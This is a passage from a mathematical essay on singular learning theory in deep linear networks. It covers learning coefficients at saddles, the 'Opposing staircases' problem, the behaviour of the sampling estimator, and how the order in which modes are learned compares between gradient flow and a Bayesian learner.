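The learning coefficient for rank r applies when a rank-r matrix generated the data. But when gradient flow pauses near a rank-r saddle, the target has more than r modes, so nearby weights that partly fit a missing mode have lower loss than the saddle.

In the one-number network, with loss ½(ab − s)², the weights near the origin that have lower loss than the saddle are those for which a and b have the same sign. They fill half of any small square centred at the origin. As ε goes to zero, the area where the loss is at most ε above the saddle's, including where it is lower, therefore approaches half the square instead of zero. Lau and colleagues' definition excludes this case because it requires a ball around the point in which no other point has lower loss.

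The free energy of a region around the saddle doesn't give the saddle an ordinary learning coefficient either. Chen and colleagues derive their formula for regions that have a minimizing point in their interior, but in a region around a saddle the loss is lowest on the edge. In a small disc around the origin, for example, the loss is lowest at the two edge points where a = b. It rises linearly as we move inwards from these points and quadratically as we move along the edge, so the area where the loss is within ε of this minimum is of order ε^(3/2). In a small square, the lowest points are two corners. The loss rises linearly along both sides, so the area is of order ε². The exponent therefore depends on the shape of the region, which has nothing to do with the saddle.

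### The "Opposing staircases" problem

In September 2026, Levine posed finding a replacement as an open problem called "Opposing staircases". The phrase comes from Chen and colleagues, who used it for training runs in which each drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated learning coefficient.

Levine's problem is to define the right local invariant for a deep linear network at the saddle where it fits only the k strongest modes, compute it, and prove or refute that it increases as gradient flow descends from saddle to saddle. Levine wants the invariant that controls generalization for a Bayesian learner, whose expected error after n observations is about λ/n when the model can represent the truth. He suggests one candidate definition and, as a first check, running the sampling estimator along a simulated path from saddle to saddle.

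No solution appears to have been published as of December 2026, but for two layers we can calculate three candidates with the tools already introduced.

### First candidate: the two-sided exponent

Levine's own candidate uses the volume of weights near the saddle whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. This volume does shrink to zero as ε does, because it excludes weights whose loss is more than ε below the saddle's. The two-sided exponent is the power of ε at which the volume shrinks.

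Existing theory covers the two-sided exponent. Let f be the loss minus its value at the saddle. The condition |f| ≤ ε is the same as f² ≤ ε², so the exponent is twice the ordinary learning coefficient for an excess loss of f². Algebraic geometers call this exponent the real log canonical threshold of f. The general facts in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* imply that it is a positive rational number and does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

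In the one-number network, f = −s·ab + ½(ab)². The second term is negligible near the origin, so |f| ≤ ε holds roughly where |ab| ≤ ε/s. This is again the region around the crossing axes, with area of order ε·log(1/ε). The two-sided exponent at the saddle is therefore 1, with multiplicity 2.

At a perfect fit, no weights have lower loss, so the two-sided exponent equals the ordinary coefficient, which is 1/2. The two-sided exponent falls from 1 to 1/2 as the network learns its only mode, so it need not rise as the loss falls.

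In larger networks the two-sided exponent hardly changes from saddle to saddle, because it can never exceed 1. This bound holds because f takes both signs arbitrarily close to any saddle. For example, Martin and colleagues calculate that at the intermediate saddles of their model, the loss falls in one direction and rises in another.

A continuous function that takes both signs must be zero in between, so the zero set of f separates the positive region from the negative one. It is a hypersurface, with one dimension fewer than the weight space. The bound on the exponent follows in three steps:

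1. Choose a point near the saddle where f is positive and another where it is negative. Around each, take a ball small enough that f keeps its sign.
2. Join the two balls by parallel line segments. Each segment contains a point where f is zero. If f changes at a rate of at most K along the segments, then |f| ≤ ε on a length of at least ε/K around that point.
3. Add up these lengths over all the segments. The total volume is at least a constant times ε, so the exponent is at most 1.

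This argument does not use linearity, so it applies to any network with a differentiable loss.

For 4 × 4 matrices, four hidden units and a full-rank target with distinct singular values, the exponent is exactly 1 at every saddle that training visits. The Hessian at the rank-r saddle has 16 positive eigenvalues and (4 − r)² negative ones. The remaining directions run along the set of critical points, where the loss is constant. In suitable coordinates, f is therefore a sum of 16 squares minus a sum of (4 − r)² others.

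Away from the critical points, f has a nonzero slope wherever it is zero, so the weights with |f| ≤ ε form a layer with thickness proportional to ε. The weights within about √ε of the critical points add a volume of order ε^(17/2) at most, which is negligible. The exponent is therefore 1, with multiplicity 1. At the perfect fit there are no negative eigenvalues, and the exponent rises to 16/2 = 8.

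A point where the gradient is not zero also has a two-sided exponent of 1 with multiplicity 1, so in this network the exponent does not distinguish a saddle from a non-critical point. It measures how plentiful weights with nearly the same loss are, and those weights may compute quite different functions. The number of negative eigenvalues, which is 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0 for ranks 0 to 4, is more informative, but it falls along with the loss.

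The multiplicity can still distinguish some saddles that have the same exponent. In the three-layer network with one weight per layer, f is approximately −s·abc near the origin, so the exponent is 1 and the multiplicity is 3. At the less flat saddles, where only two of the weights are zero, the exponent is also 1 but the multiplicity is 2.

### Second candidate: a narrower network

We can also turn the saddle into a minimum by deleting the unused hidden units. The narrower network has r hidden units, and the best rank-r fit has the lowest loss this network can reach, so the ordinary learning coefficient applies.

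Near the best fit, the narrow network can compute every nearby matrix of rank r. These matrices form a smooth set of dimension r(M + N − r), where M and N are again the numbers of outputs and inputs. If the strongest missing mode is weaker than every fitted one, the loss rises quadratically in all these directions, so

λ = r(M + N − r)/2.

The condition on the modes matters because the network could otherwise lower its loss by turning a fitted mode towards a missing one. Suppose that one hidden unit carries a fitted mode with singular value sᵢ, and that a missing mode has singular value sⱼ. Let the unit respond to the missing input pattern with a small weight y and contribute to the missing output pattern with a small weight x. To second order, the loss changes by

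½sᵢ(x² + y²) − sⱼxy.

This is positive for all nonzero x and y exactly when sᵢ > sⱼ.

For 4 × 4 matrices, the second candidate gives 0, 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 8 for ranks 0 to 4. In general, going from rank r to rank r + 1 adds (M + N − 2r − 1)/2. This is always positive, so the candidate increases with rank, as Levine's picture requires. It does not depend on the number of hidden units in the original network, and the plateaus of gradient flow hardly depend on that number either.

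In the wide network, the second candidate is also half the rank of the derivative of the parameter-to-function map at the balanced saddle. Both weight matrices have rank r there, so the derivative has rank r(M + N − r). This rank is the number of independent ways the function can change at first order.

A Bayesian statistician would use this coefficient to compare networks of different widths. It ignores the unused weights, so it does not measure a region of the wide network's own weight space. A prior density over all the weights gives zero probability to the set where the unused weights are exactly zero, so a learner with the wide network must account for the volume around that set.

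### Third candidate: a hypothetical truth of rank r

The third option is to keep the network and change the data. Let Aᵣ be the target with only its r strongest modes. If Aᵣ had generated the data, the rank-r saddle would be a perfect fit, and λ would have the value that Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula gives for rank r. Writing G = A − Aᵣ for the missing modes, we can compare the real loss with the hypothetical one:

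½‖W₂W₁ − A‖² = ½‖W₂W₁ − Aᵣ‖² − ⟨G, W₂W₁⟩ + ½‖G‖²,

where ⟨G, W₂W₁⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The first term on the right is the hypothetical loss. The second is what allows the real loss to drop below its value at the saddle, and the third is a constant. By leaving out the second term, the third candidate measures how plentiful the weights are that compute nearly the same function as the saddle, whether or not the small differences improve the fit to the real data.

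In a square network with a full-rank target, saddles that compute the same function have the same local learning coefficient, although weights that compute the same function can differ in this coefficient elsewhere. The critical-point equations require the outputs of W₂ to be orthogonal to the 4 − r missing output patterns, so W₂ has rank at most r. The same argument, applied to the input patterns, shows that W₁ also has rank at most r. Every rank-r saddle therefore lies in the lowest stratum of its fibre, where the local coefficient equals the value from the formula.

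The next table gives the three candidates for 4 × 4 matrices with four hidden units:

| Modes fitted | Two-sided exponent | Network of width r | Hypothetical truth of rank r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The three definitions agree only at the perfect fit, where they all equal the ordinary learning coefficient. As the one-number network learns its only mode, the two-sided exponent falls from 1 to 1/2, the width-r coefficient rises from 0 to 1/2, and the hypothetical-truth coefficient stays at 1/2. Whether the opposing staircase exists therefore depends on which definition we choose.

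At any depth, the hypothetical-truth coefficient never decreases as the rank rises, so it satisfies a weak version of Levine's picture. But it can stay constant. With eight hidden units instead of four, it is 8 at every rank, although the saddles remain and the other two columns of the table do not change. In a diagonal network with d coefficients, it is d/2 at every saddle.

The hypothetical-truth coefficient is also the only one of the three for which Levine's condition about generalization holds directly, because if the truth has rank r, the wide network's expected error is about λ/n. The real target has more modes, so this value can describe the trained network only while the sample is too small to reveal them. The width-r coefficient rises at every plateau but belongs to a different network. None of the three candidates both rises at every step and controls generalization in the network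 that gradient flow trains.

### What the sampling estimator returns at a saddle

Lau and colleagues' estimator can be computed at any weights w*, including a saddle. As before, it multiplies the average excess loss of the sampled weights by t = n/log n. The Gaussian factor exp(−½γ‖w − w*‖²) keeps the samples near w*, and γ sets its strength. The rest of the sampling density is higher where the loss is lower, and at a saddle some nearby weights have lower loss than w*, so the average excess can be negative.

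We can calculate the result for the one-number network, using the expected loss in place of Lₙ. Near the origin, the loss differs from the saddle's by about −s·ab. If γ is larger than ts, the samples have an approximately Gaussian distribution around the saddle, and the estimate is

−(ts)² / (γ² − (ts)²).

The estimate is negative for every such γ. With 1,000 observations and s = 1, ts is about 145, so the estimate is −0.02 for γ = 1,000 and −1.1 for γ = 200, although the saddle is the same. It falls further as γ approaches 145.

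When γ is well below ts, the localising term can no longer hold the samples. No barrier stops them on the way down, because *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026) shows that a path of decreasing loss leads from every saddle of a deep linear network to a global minimum. In the one-number network, the line a = b is such a path. Once the samples have settled around the perfect fits, the estimate is approximately

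λ − ½ts²,

where λ = 1/2 is the coefficient at the perfect fits. For 1,000 observations and s = 1, this is about −72. The estimate keeps falling as n grows, so it is not approaching any exponent of the saddle.

Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ between 1 and 10, far below the 145 that this example would need. A much larger γ creates a different error. In a direction where the loss curves upward with curvature h, the estimator returns

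½ · th/(th + γ)

instead of the correct contribution of ½. Accuracy therefore requires γ to be much smaller than th, while holding the samples at the saddle requires γ to be larger than ts. In the one-number network the upward and downward curvatures are both of size s. Any γ strong enough to hold the samples thus reduces the contribution of the upward direction to less than 1/4. No choice of γ satisfies both requirements.

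The estimate also depends on the length of the sampling run. Chen and colleagues used 500 steps with a step size of 0.001 and γ = 1 for their toy model. With these settings and 1,000 observations, the distance from the saddle in the one-number example grows by a factor of e about every 14 steps, so the samples reach the perfect fits early in the run. Stopping sooner would give a less negative estimate, but its value would depend on when we stopped.

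In their troubleshooting advice, Lau and colleagues explain that estimates can be negative when w* is not near a local minimum, and also when w* is a true minimum but the samples reach a region with lower loss. Smaller steps or shorter runs make this less likely but risk exploring too little, and too large a γ makes the estimator insensitive to the local geometry. Even for a minimum, they only conjecture that the version with a Gaussian localising term recovers λ under suitable conditions on γ.

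*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) recommends making γ as small as possible without letting the samples escape to better optima, which meant a γ of 300 for a one-layer language model. The paper also warns that settings that work well at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints. This is especially concerning for a staircase, where the early checkpoints are the ones near saddles.

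### Running the estimator along a staircase

If the samples escape to the perfect fits from every plateau, the estimates form an opposing staircase whatever the true invariant does. Each one is then approximately the coefficient at the perfect fit minus t times the remaining loss. For a 3 × 3 target with singular values 3, 2 and 1, the coefficient at the perfect fit is 4.5. With 1,000 observations, the estimates would be as follows:

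| Modes fitted | Loss | Approximate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −1,009 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −357 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −68 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 |

The estimates rise at every step, but each is just a constant minus t times the loss. The check Levine suggests could therefore appear to confirm the opposing staircase without measuring degeneracy. Chen and colleagues also obtained negative estimates at highly singular critical points in their toy model, and considered the ordering correct even though the values were wrong. In a linear network, correct ordering alone is weak evidence, because escaping samples would also produce it.

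We can avoid this problem by replacing the training outputs at each checkpoint with those of the current network. The current weights then fit the data perfectly, so the samples cannot reach a lower loss. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, generated test data this way, using the same random weights at which they estimated the coefficient. Along a staircase, the procedure would estimate the third candidate, the coefficient for a hypothetical truth. For the 4 × 4 network with four hidden units, the exact values at the saddles rise by only 1, ½, ½ and 0, so the estimator would have to be accurate to show the steps.

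When training starts from random weights, the end-to-end matrix has full rank at almost every moment, even if most of its singular values are tiny. In the 4 × 4 network, the exact local coefficient of the relabelled problem is therefore 8 almost throughout training and does not form a staircase. The estimates can still show steps because a very weak mode is indistinguishable from zero in a finite sample.

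Removing a mode of strength w from the current network raises the loss on the relabelled data by ½w², and the estimator cannot detect loss differences much smaller than 1/t. The threshold for detecting a mode is therefore near w = √(2/t), which is about 0.12 for 1,000 observations and 0.005 for a million. A mode with s = 1 passes the lower threshold about 1.6 units of time before the higher one, so the step in estimated complexity would appear earlier in the same training run if the estimator used more data.

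## When a Bayesian learner takes up the next mode

A Bayesian learner needs enough observations to distinguish a weak mode from no mode, so the order in which it takes up modes depends on how many observations each one requires. With whitened inputs and unit-variance output noise, we can calculate this number for each mode and compare it with the time gradient flow takes to learn it.

### The usual comparison

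Suppose the learner has taken up the r strongest modes of the target, and the next one has singular value s. Fitting this mode lowers the expected loss by ½s², which is worth ½ns² over n observations. It also raises the learning coefficient by some amount Δλ. If we ignore constants in the free energy formula, rank r + 1 has the lower free energy when

½ns² > Δλ log n.

The critical sample size is the n at which the two sides are equal, so n/log n = 2Δλ/s². If s is half as large, the learner needs slightly more than four times as many observations.

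The comparison treats rank r and rank r + 1 as two alternatives, each with its own minimum of the loss. This is true of separate networks with r and r + 1 hidden units, but not of a single wide network, where the best rank-r fit is a saddle.

### Choosing between networks of different widths

Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer, who wrote *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, study this choice. They tabulate λ for networks with 5 outputs and 3 inputs:

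| Hidden units | True rank 0 | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | True rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | – |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

For a target with a single mode, s = 0.25, we can compare a network with no hidden units, which always outputs zero, to a network with one hidden unit. The standard criterion, BIC, adds a penalty of ½ log n for each dimension of the set of functions a network can compute. The 5 × 3 matrices of rank one form a seven-dimensional set, so Δλ = 3.5 and the critical sample size is about 740.

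This charge is too high for a weak mode. With fewer than about 1/s² = 16 observations, the data look as if the true rank were zero, and the complexity term of the one-unit network grows like 1.5 log n. It grows like 3.5 log n only after that. Joining the two at n = 1/s² gives a cost of about

1.5 log n + 2 log(ns²).

Setting this equal to ½ns² gives a critical sample size of about 520. The constant that the usual comparison ignores therefore depends on s and has a considerable effect here.

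Drton and Plummer's criterion averages the approximations for every possible true rank, weighting each by the criterion's own score for the network of that rank. They do this rather than estimate the true rank and look up λ because even an arbitrarily weak mode changes λ from 1.5 to 3.5. The averaging gives one quadratic equation for each width, with a single positive solution. In our example, the criterion switches to one hidden unit when ½ns² is very nearly 1.5 log n + log 2, at about 295 observations. The milder penalty addresses a known fault of BIC, which in simulations tends to choose ranks that are too small.

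The penalty affects when the learner adds a mode but not which mode it adds, because every choice of r modes has the same penalty. It could still make the learner skip a rank. Chen and colleagues show that, if constants do not matter, transitions can occur one after another only if each lowers the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. BIC adds penalties of 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 for the three modes, so the second mode adds less than the first. Under these penalties, if s₂ is more than about 0.85 times s₁, one hidden unit is never the best choice, and the learner adds both modes together. But for weak modes the relevant penalties are those in the column for true rank 0, where each hidden unit adds 1.5. The extra penalties depend only on ns², so when s₁ and s₂ are both small and differ by a fixed ratio, the learner adds the stronger mode first.

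### One mode, integrated exactly

In a single wide network, there are no separate alternatives to compare, but for one mode we can calculate the whole integral. Let the network have weights a and b with independent standard Gaussian priors, and let the target be s > 0. Leaving out a factor that does not depend on the weights, the probability of the data is

Z = ∫∫ φ(a)φ(b) exp(−½n(ab − s)²) da db,

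where φ is the standard Gaussian density. We have put s where real data would supply an estimate of it, which fluctuates around s by about 1/√n.

The exponential depends on the weights only through their product u = ab, so

Z = ∫ p(u) exp(−½n(u − s)²) du,

where p(u) is the prior density of the product. For Gaussian weights, p(u) = K₀(|u|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function. Near zero,

p(u) ≈ (1/π) log(1.12/|u|),

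which grows without bound. The logarithm arises in the same way as the one in the area around the crossing axes. Any smooth prior that is positive at the origin produces the same kind of peak.

The exponential in Z is a bump of width 1/√n centred at s. While s is much smaller than 1/√n, the bump covers the peak of p, and

Z ≈ (log n + 1.50)/√(2πn).

Once s is much larger than 1/√n, only the values of p near s matter. If s is also well below 1,

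Z ≈ (2 log(1/s) + 0.23)/√(2πn).

The negative logarithm of the first expression is ½ log n − log log n plus a constant, which corresponds to λ = ½ and m = 2. The second gives λ = ½ and m = 1. The two expressions are about equal when n ≈ 1/s². Around this sample size, the factor that had grown as log n levels off near log(1/s²). Z is a smooth function of n, so the free energy has no kink.

The posterior density of the product is proportional to p(u)·exp(−½n(u − s)²). For s = 0.1, numerical integration gives:

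| Observations n | ns² | Posterior mean of ab, divided by s | Posterior standard deviation, divided by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The peak of the prior pulls the product towards zero, and this pull weakens steadily as the number of observations, n, grows. At n = 100, the uncertainty is about as large as the mode. The learner takes up the mode gradually, as n grows more than a hundredfold.

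The same reasoning extends to larger networks. Let λ_r be the learning coefficient of the wide network when the true rank is r. The complexity term grows like λ_r log n while the next mode is too weak to detect, and like λ_(r+1) log n once it is detectable. If we join these two forms at n = 1/s², the mode adds about (λ_(r+1) − λ_r)·log(ns²) to the complexity term and improves the fit by ½ns². Both amounts depend on n only through ns², so the critical sample size is proportional to 1/s², without the log n factor that appears in the usual comparison.

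The constant of proportionality grows with the size of the matrix. The largest singular value of the noise in an estimated M × N matrix is about (√M + √N)/√n, so a mode of a 4 × 4 target stands out clearly only after about 16/s² observations.

### Signals near the limit of detection

Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, study true functions that stay at this limit. Their network has one hidden unit with outgoing weight a and N incoming weights b₁, …, b_N. The true function has strength s = t/√n, so it weakens as the sample grows and ns² stays fixed at t². They prove that the Bayesian learner's expected prediction error is about λ(t)/(2n), where λ(t) varies continuously with t.

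At t = 0 the value is 1, which is twice the learning coefficient ½ for a true function of zero. As t grows it approaches N, twice the coefficient for a true function that is not zero. The route between them depends on N:

- With N = 2, λ(t) rises above 2 when t exceeds about 2.8 and then comes back down towards 2.
- With N = 3, it is above 3 only for t between about 3.8 and 6.8.
- With N of 4 or more, it is always below N, so the singular network predicts better than ordinary linear regression for every t.

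The learning coefficient jumps when a mode appears in the truth, but the learner's prediction error at a given sample size does not.

At this scale, by contrast, choosing between separate models by free energy can select the worse predictor. Watanabe and Amari also show that, for any fixed t and a large enough sample, the free energy is lower for the model that always outputs zero, because the gain in fit from a hidden unit stays near ½t² while the penalty grows with log n. Yet with t = 5 and N = 4, the zero model has an error of 25/(2n), while the network with a hidden unit has an error below 4/(2n).

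The one-number network shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. Suppose s = 0.1 and the learner gives equal prior probability to the network ab and to a model that always outputs zero. The network's posterior probability is 26% after 100 observations, 50% after about 470 and 90% after 1,000. But within the network, the posterior mean is already 73% of s after 100 observations.

### Why there is no jump

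A jump requires two separate regions that compete for the posterior. In the one-number network, we can check whether the saddle at the origin ever has such a region by looking for peaks of the posterior density over (a, b). Setting the derivatives to zero gives

a = n(s − ab)·b and b = n(s − ab)·a.

For n up to 1/s, the only solution is the origin, where the density has its single peak. For larger n, the origin becomes a saddle of the density, and two mirror-image peaks move away from it, at a = b = ±√(s − 1/n). The product ab at these peaks is s − 1/n, which rises continuously from zero. With s = 0.1, the peaks leave the origin at n = 10, and their product is 0.09 by n = 100. The density never has a peak at the origin and a peak near the perfect fit at the same time.

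By contrast, the pentagon and the hexagon in Chen and colleagues' paper are separate minima, each inside its own region of weights. If we consider only these two and use the paper's losses, learning coefficients and estimates of the prior's contribution, the hexagon's share of the posterior rises from 12% at about 490 observations to 88% at about 710. In between, the posterior is a mixture of near-pentagons and near-hexagons. Physicists call this kind of change a first-order transition.

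The two kinds of change also scale differently. At a transition between separate minima, the gain in fit is about Δλ log n, so a transition at larger n spans a smaller fraction of that n. In the wide linear network, the change depends on ns², apart from slowly varying logarithms. A mode ten times weaker therefore needs a hundred times as many observations, but the change is about as gradual on a logarithmic scale.

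Chen and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them. But in a deep linear network, no barrier separates a saddle from the perfect fits, so the posterior can shift gradually along a route that gradient flow can also follow.

### Sample sizes beside training times

We can now put the two orders next to each other. The switching times for gradient flow come from the logistic curve, and the sample sizes are the scale 1/s² at which a mode becomes detectable:

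| Singular value s | Switching time, w(0) = 10⁻⁶ | Switching time, w(0) = 10⁻¹² | Sample size 1/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 26.9 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 52.5 | 16 |

Both accounts put the modes in the same order, but the intervals differ. Halving s roughly doubles the training time and quadruples the sample size. If the output noise has variance τ² instead of 1, the sample sizes become τ²/s². The training times do not change, because noise adds only a constant to the expected loss.

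The orders agree because the switching time and the number of observations a mode needs both fall as s rises, so modes with larger s come first in each order. This does not depend on the learning coefficient λ. The switching time, ln(s/w(0))/(2s), does not contain λ, and although λ affects how many observations a mode needs, it does not put a weak mode ahead of a strong one. The orders agree even when λ is the same for every rank, as it is in a network with a very wide hidden layer.

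The clearest case is a diagonal network with independent priors, where the posterior splits into separate one-mode problems and the integral above is exact for each coefficient. The coefficients become detectable in the same order that gradient flow learns them, even though λ is the same for every target.

The order in which gradient flow learns the modes depends on the layered parametrization. If we fit the same target by ordinary linear regression, with one weight β for each coefficient, gradient flow gives dβ/dt = s − β. Every coefficient that starts at zero then reaches half its target at time 0.69, whatever s is, so training has no order. This model has no singular points, yet a Bayesian learner with a broad prior still detects the coefficients at around 1/s² observations, strongest first. With whitened inputs, the Bayesian order therefore doesn't require singularities, while the dynamical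 order comes from the product of weights, which makes each mode's growth rate depend on s. When inputs have unequal variances, the growth rate and the gain in fit no longer depend on a single number.

### What the volume of exact factorizations favours

Another way to count weights gives each end-to-end matrix an entropy. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network*, define it as the logarithm of the volume of all balanced weights whose product is exactly that matrix. For an invertible d × d matrix with singular values σ₁, …, σ_d and a network with L layers, the entropy is a constant plus

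½ Σ log[(σᵢ² − σⱼ²)/(σᵢ^(2/L) − σⱼ^(2/L))],

where the sum runs over all pairs i < j. With two layers, each fraction simplifies to σᵢ + σⱼ.

This entropy favours high rank, so it does not offer a geometric reason for both orders. In *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025) add it to the loss to form a free energy, E(X) − S(X)/β, where E is the loss, S the entropy and β an inverse temperature. For convex losses that treat all singular values alike, they prove that every minimizer of the free energy has equal, positive singular values and therefore full rank. For example, the loss ½(σ₁² + σ₂²) by itself is lowest at the zero matrix, but with two layers and β = 100, the entropy moves the minimum to σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.05.

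Squared distance from a target is not a loss of this type, but the 2 × 2 case with two layers is easy to work out. The free energy is lowest when

σᵢ = sᵢ + 1/(2β(σ₁ + σ₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the target's singular values. For a target with singular values 1 and 0 and β = 100, both singular values of the solution are about 0.005 higher than in the target. The entropy adds a little of a mode that the target lacks, whereas the Bayesian prior in the one-mode integral pulls a weak mode towards zero.

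The entropy and the Bayesian integral disagree because they measure different volumes. The entropy includes only balanced weights that compute one matrix exactly. The Bayesian integral also includes unbalanced weights and weights that compute nearly the same matrix, and a low-rank matrix has many of these. In the one-number network, the entropy is the same for every nonzero product, while the prior density of the product peaks at zero.

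The entropy formula also does not directly cover low-rank matrices. *The geometry of the deep linear network* (2024) restricts it to full-rank matrices because zero singular values need separate treatment. Chen, Kotwal and Menon leave open what role the entropy plays when gradient flow recovers a low-rank matrix from partial measurements.

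## Linear models in which the two orders differ

With whitened inputs and small, equal initial weights, gradient flow and a Bayesian learner both learn modes from strongest to weakest. We can test whether the shared geometry is responsible by changing the inputs, the initial weights or the training noise while keeping the architecture fixed. These changes don't move the rank strata, so a change in either order must have another cause.

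### Inputs with unequal variances

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The inputs are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. Apart from noise, the first output is 0.5x₁ and the second is 1.5x₂, so the target matrix A is diagonal with slopes 0.5 and 1.5. For inputs with covariance matrix Σ, Zhang and colleagues give the gradient equations

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁Σ),  dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁Σ)W₁ᵀ,

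where C = AΣ is the covariance between outputs and inputs. With whitened inputs, as in the model of Martin and colleagues, Σ is the identity and C equals A. Here C has the entries 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 1.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Near the origin W₂W₁ is negligible, so the weights grow at rates set by the singular values of C, which are 2 and 1.5. If the weights are balanced and aligned, the estimate w of a slope β whose input has variance v obeys

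dw/dt = 2v·w(β − w),

and its switching time is about ln(β/w(0))/(2βv). Starting from 10⁻⁶, gradient flow learns the slope of 0.5 at time 3.3 and the slope of 1.5 at time 4.7.

The gain in fit depends instead on β²v, the output variance that the input explains, because fitting a slope lowers the expected loss by ½β²v. The explained variances are 1 and 2.25. Excluding noise, the loss starts at 1.625. Gradient flow first fits the slope with the smaller explained variance, which lowers the loss to 1.125, although fitting the other slope would lower it to 0.5.

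For a Bayesian learner with a broad prior, the explained variance β²v takes the place of s², so a slope becomes detectable after about τ²/(β²v) observations, where τ² is the variance of the output noise. With τ² = 100, the slope of 1.5 becomes detectable after about 44 observations and the slope of 0.5 after about 100, which reverses their order under gradient flow. The learning coefficient cannot account for the difference, because this network would have λ = 2 and m = 2 whichever rank-one matrix were the truth.

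In general, suppose β₁ is smaller than β₂ but has the larger covariance. The orders differ when the ratio of the covariances, c₁/c₂, is below β₂/β₁. In the example, these ratios are 1.33 and 3.

Changing the units of an input can by itself reverse the dynamical order. If we record x₁ in units twice as large, its variance falls from 4 to 1 and its slope rises from 0.5 to 1. The covariance falls from 2 to 1, the switching time becomes 6.9, and gradient flow learns the other slope first. The explained variance is still 1, so the order for a Bayesian learner with a broad prior does not change. λ does not change either.

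*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes the same effect in networks that combine two sensors, under the name "superficial modality preference". In its toy task, the network learns one sensor's signal first even though the other's lowers the loss more.

### Which saddle of a given rank

When the inputs are not whitened, explained variance also determines where the saddles are. Zhang and colleagues list the critical points using the eigenvectors of CΣ⁻¹Cᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the explained variances. Each choice of r eigenvectors gives one critical function of rank r. But growth away from the origin follows the singular vectors of C, which generally point in other directions. Zhang and colleagues call it "a non-trivial open problem" to determine which rank-r saddle the model approaches during training. This difficulty does not arise in the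 example above because both matrices are diagonal.

They also estimated the plateau lengths of a linear network that distinguishes two handwritten digits. For the second plateau, they removed the eigenvector with the largest explained variance and took the largest singular value of what remained. This value was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, and 1.38 for the harder pair 3 and 5, roughly in line with the plateau lengths. The calculation assumes that training first visits the best rank-one fit. In the two-slope example, it would remove the slope of 1.5 and predict growth at rate 2 during the second plateau, but the slope not yet learned grows at rate 1.5.

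The first saddle in that example is unusual because the network can escape it by turning the hidden unit in use towards the missing slope. This lowers the loss because the missing slope explains more variance than the fitted one. In a network with one hidden unit, this is the only way out. Starting from small enough weights, the unit fits the slope of 0.5, turns away from it at a rate of about 0.43, and ends at the slope of 1.5. With two hidden units, the unused part of the network grows at the faster rate of 1.5, so the network adds the second slope and keeps the first.

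### Unequal initial weights

Now let the inputs be whitened again, with two modes of strength 1 and 0.9. If the stronger mode starts at 10⁻⁶ and the weaker at 10⁻³, they switch on at times 6.9 and 3.8, so gradient flow learns the weaker mode first. The sample sizes at which the modes become detectable do not change, and the weaker mode still needs 1.23 times as many samples as the stronger.

An advantage much smaller than a thousandfold can reverse the order. If the stronger mode starts at 10⁻⁶, the weaker mode comes first when it starts more than about 3.6 times larger. That factor rises to about 14 if the stronger mode starts at 10⁻¹². It keeps growing as the initial weights shrink, so any fixed ratio between them eventually becomes too small to reverse the order.

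Starting the modes at different powers of the initial scale still matters in the limit. In the example, 10⁻³ is the square root of 10⁻⁶, and if both values go to zero while keeping that relation, the weaker mode always comes first. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, find the same distinction for diagonal networks. Multiplying the initial weights by fixed factors leaves the limiting path unchanged, but starting different coefficients at different powers of the common scale effectively reweights their gradients.

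Large initial weights can remove the order altogether. Suppose each mode has its own pair of weights, with a = 10 and b = 0 at the start. The network computes the zero function, as it does at the origin, but a² + b² stays close to 100 for modes of ordinary size, and

dw/dt ≈ 100(s − w).

Every mode reaches half its strength at time 0.0069, regardless of s, and there is no plateau. When the input variances are unequal, the rate is 100v, so the order depends only on input variance. For the same data, the dynamical order can therefore follow either covariance or input variance, depending on the size of the initial weights.

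There is no sharp boundary between these regimes. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, larger random weights shortened the plateaus gradually. At intermediate scales the plateaus were faint, but the network still learned roughly from simple to complex.

### A network that drops a feature

In the examples so far, what changes is which mode comes first, and the network keeps every mode it learns. When input features are correlated, gradient flow can learn a feature and later discard it. Pesme and Flammarion prove this for two-layer diagonal networks (βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ). They determine the whole path of gradient flow in the limit of vanishing initial weights, assuming only that the inputs are in general position, which random continuous data almost surely are. The path jumps between saddles, and at each saddle the nonzero coefficients fit the data as well as possible with the other coefficients fixed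 at zero.

Their two-coefficient example has two observations. If X is the matrix of inputs, XᵀX has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), and the optimum is β* = (−0.2, 2). The entry 0.1 is the value that their stated saddles require. (At least one copy of the paper shows −0.2 there, which is impossible because the entry is a sum of squares.)

The two features have a correlation of 0.63. The first has a negative coefficient at the optimum, but it is positively related to the output when used alone, because it is correlated with the second, which has a large positive coefficient.

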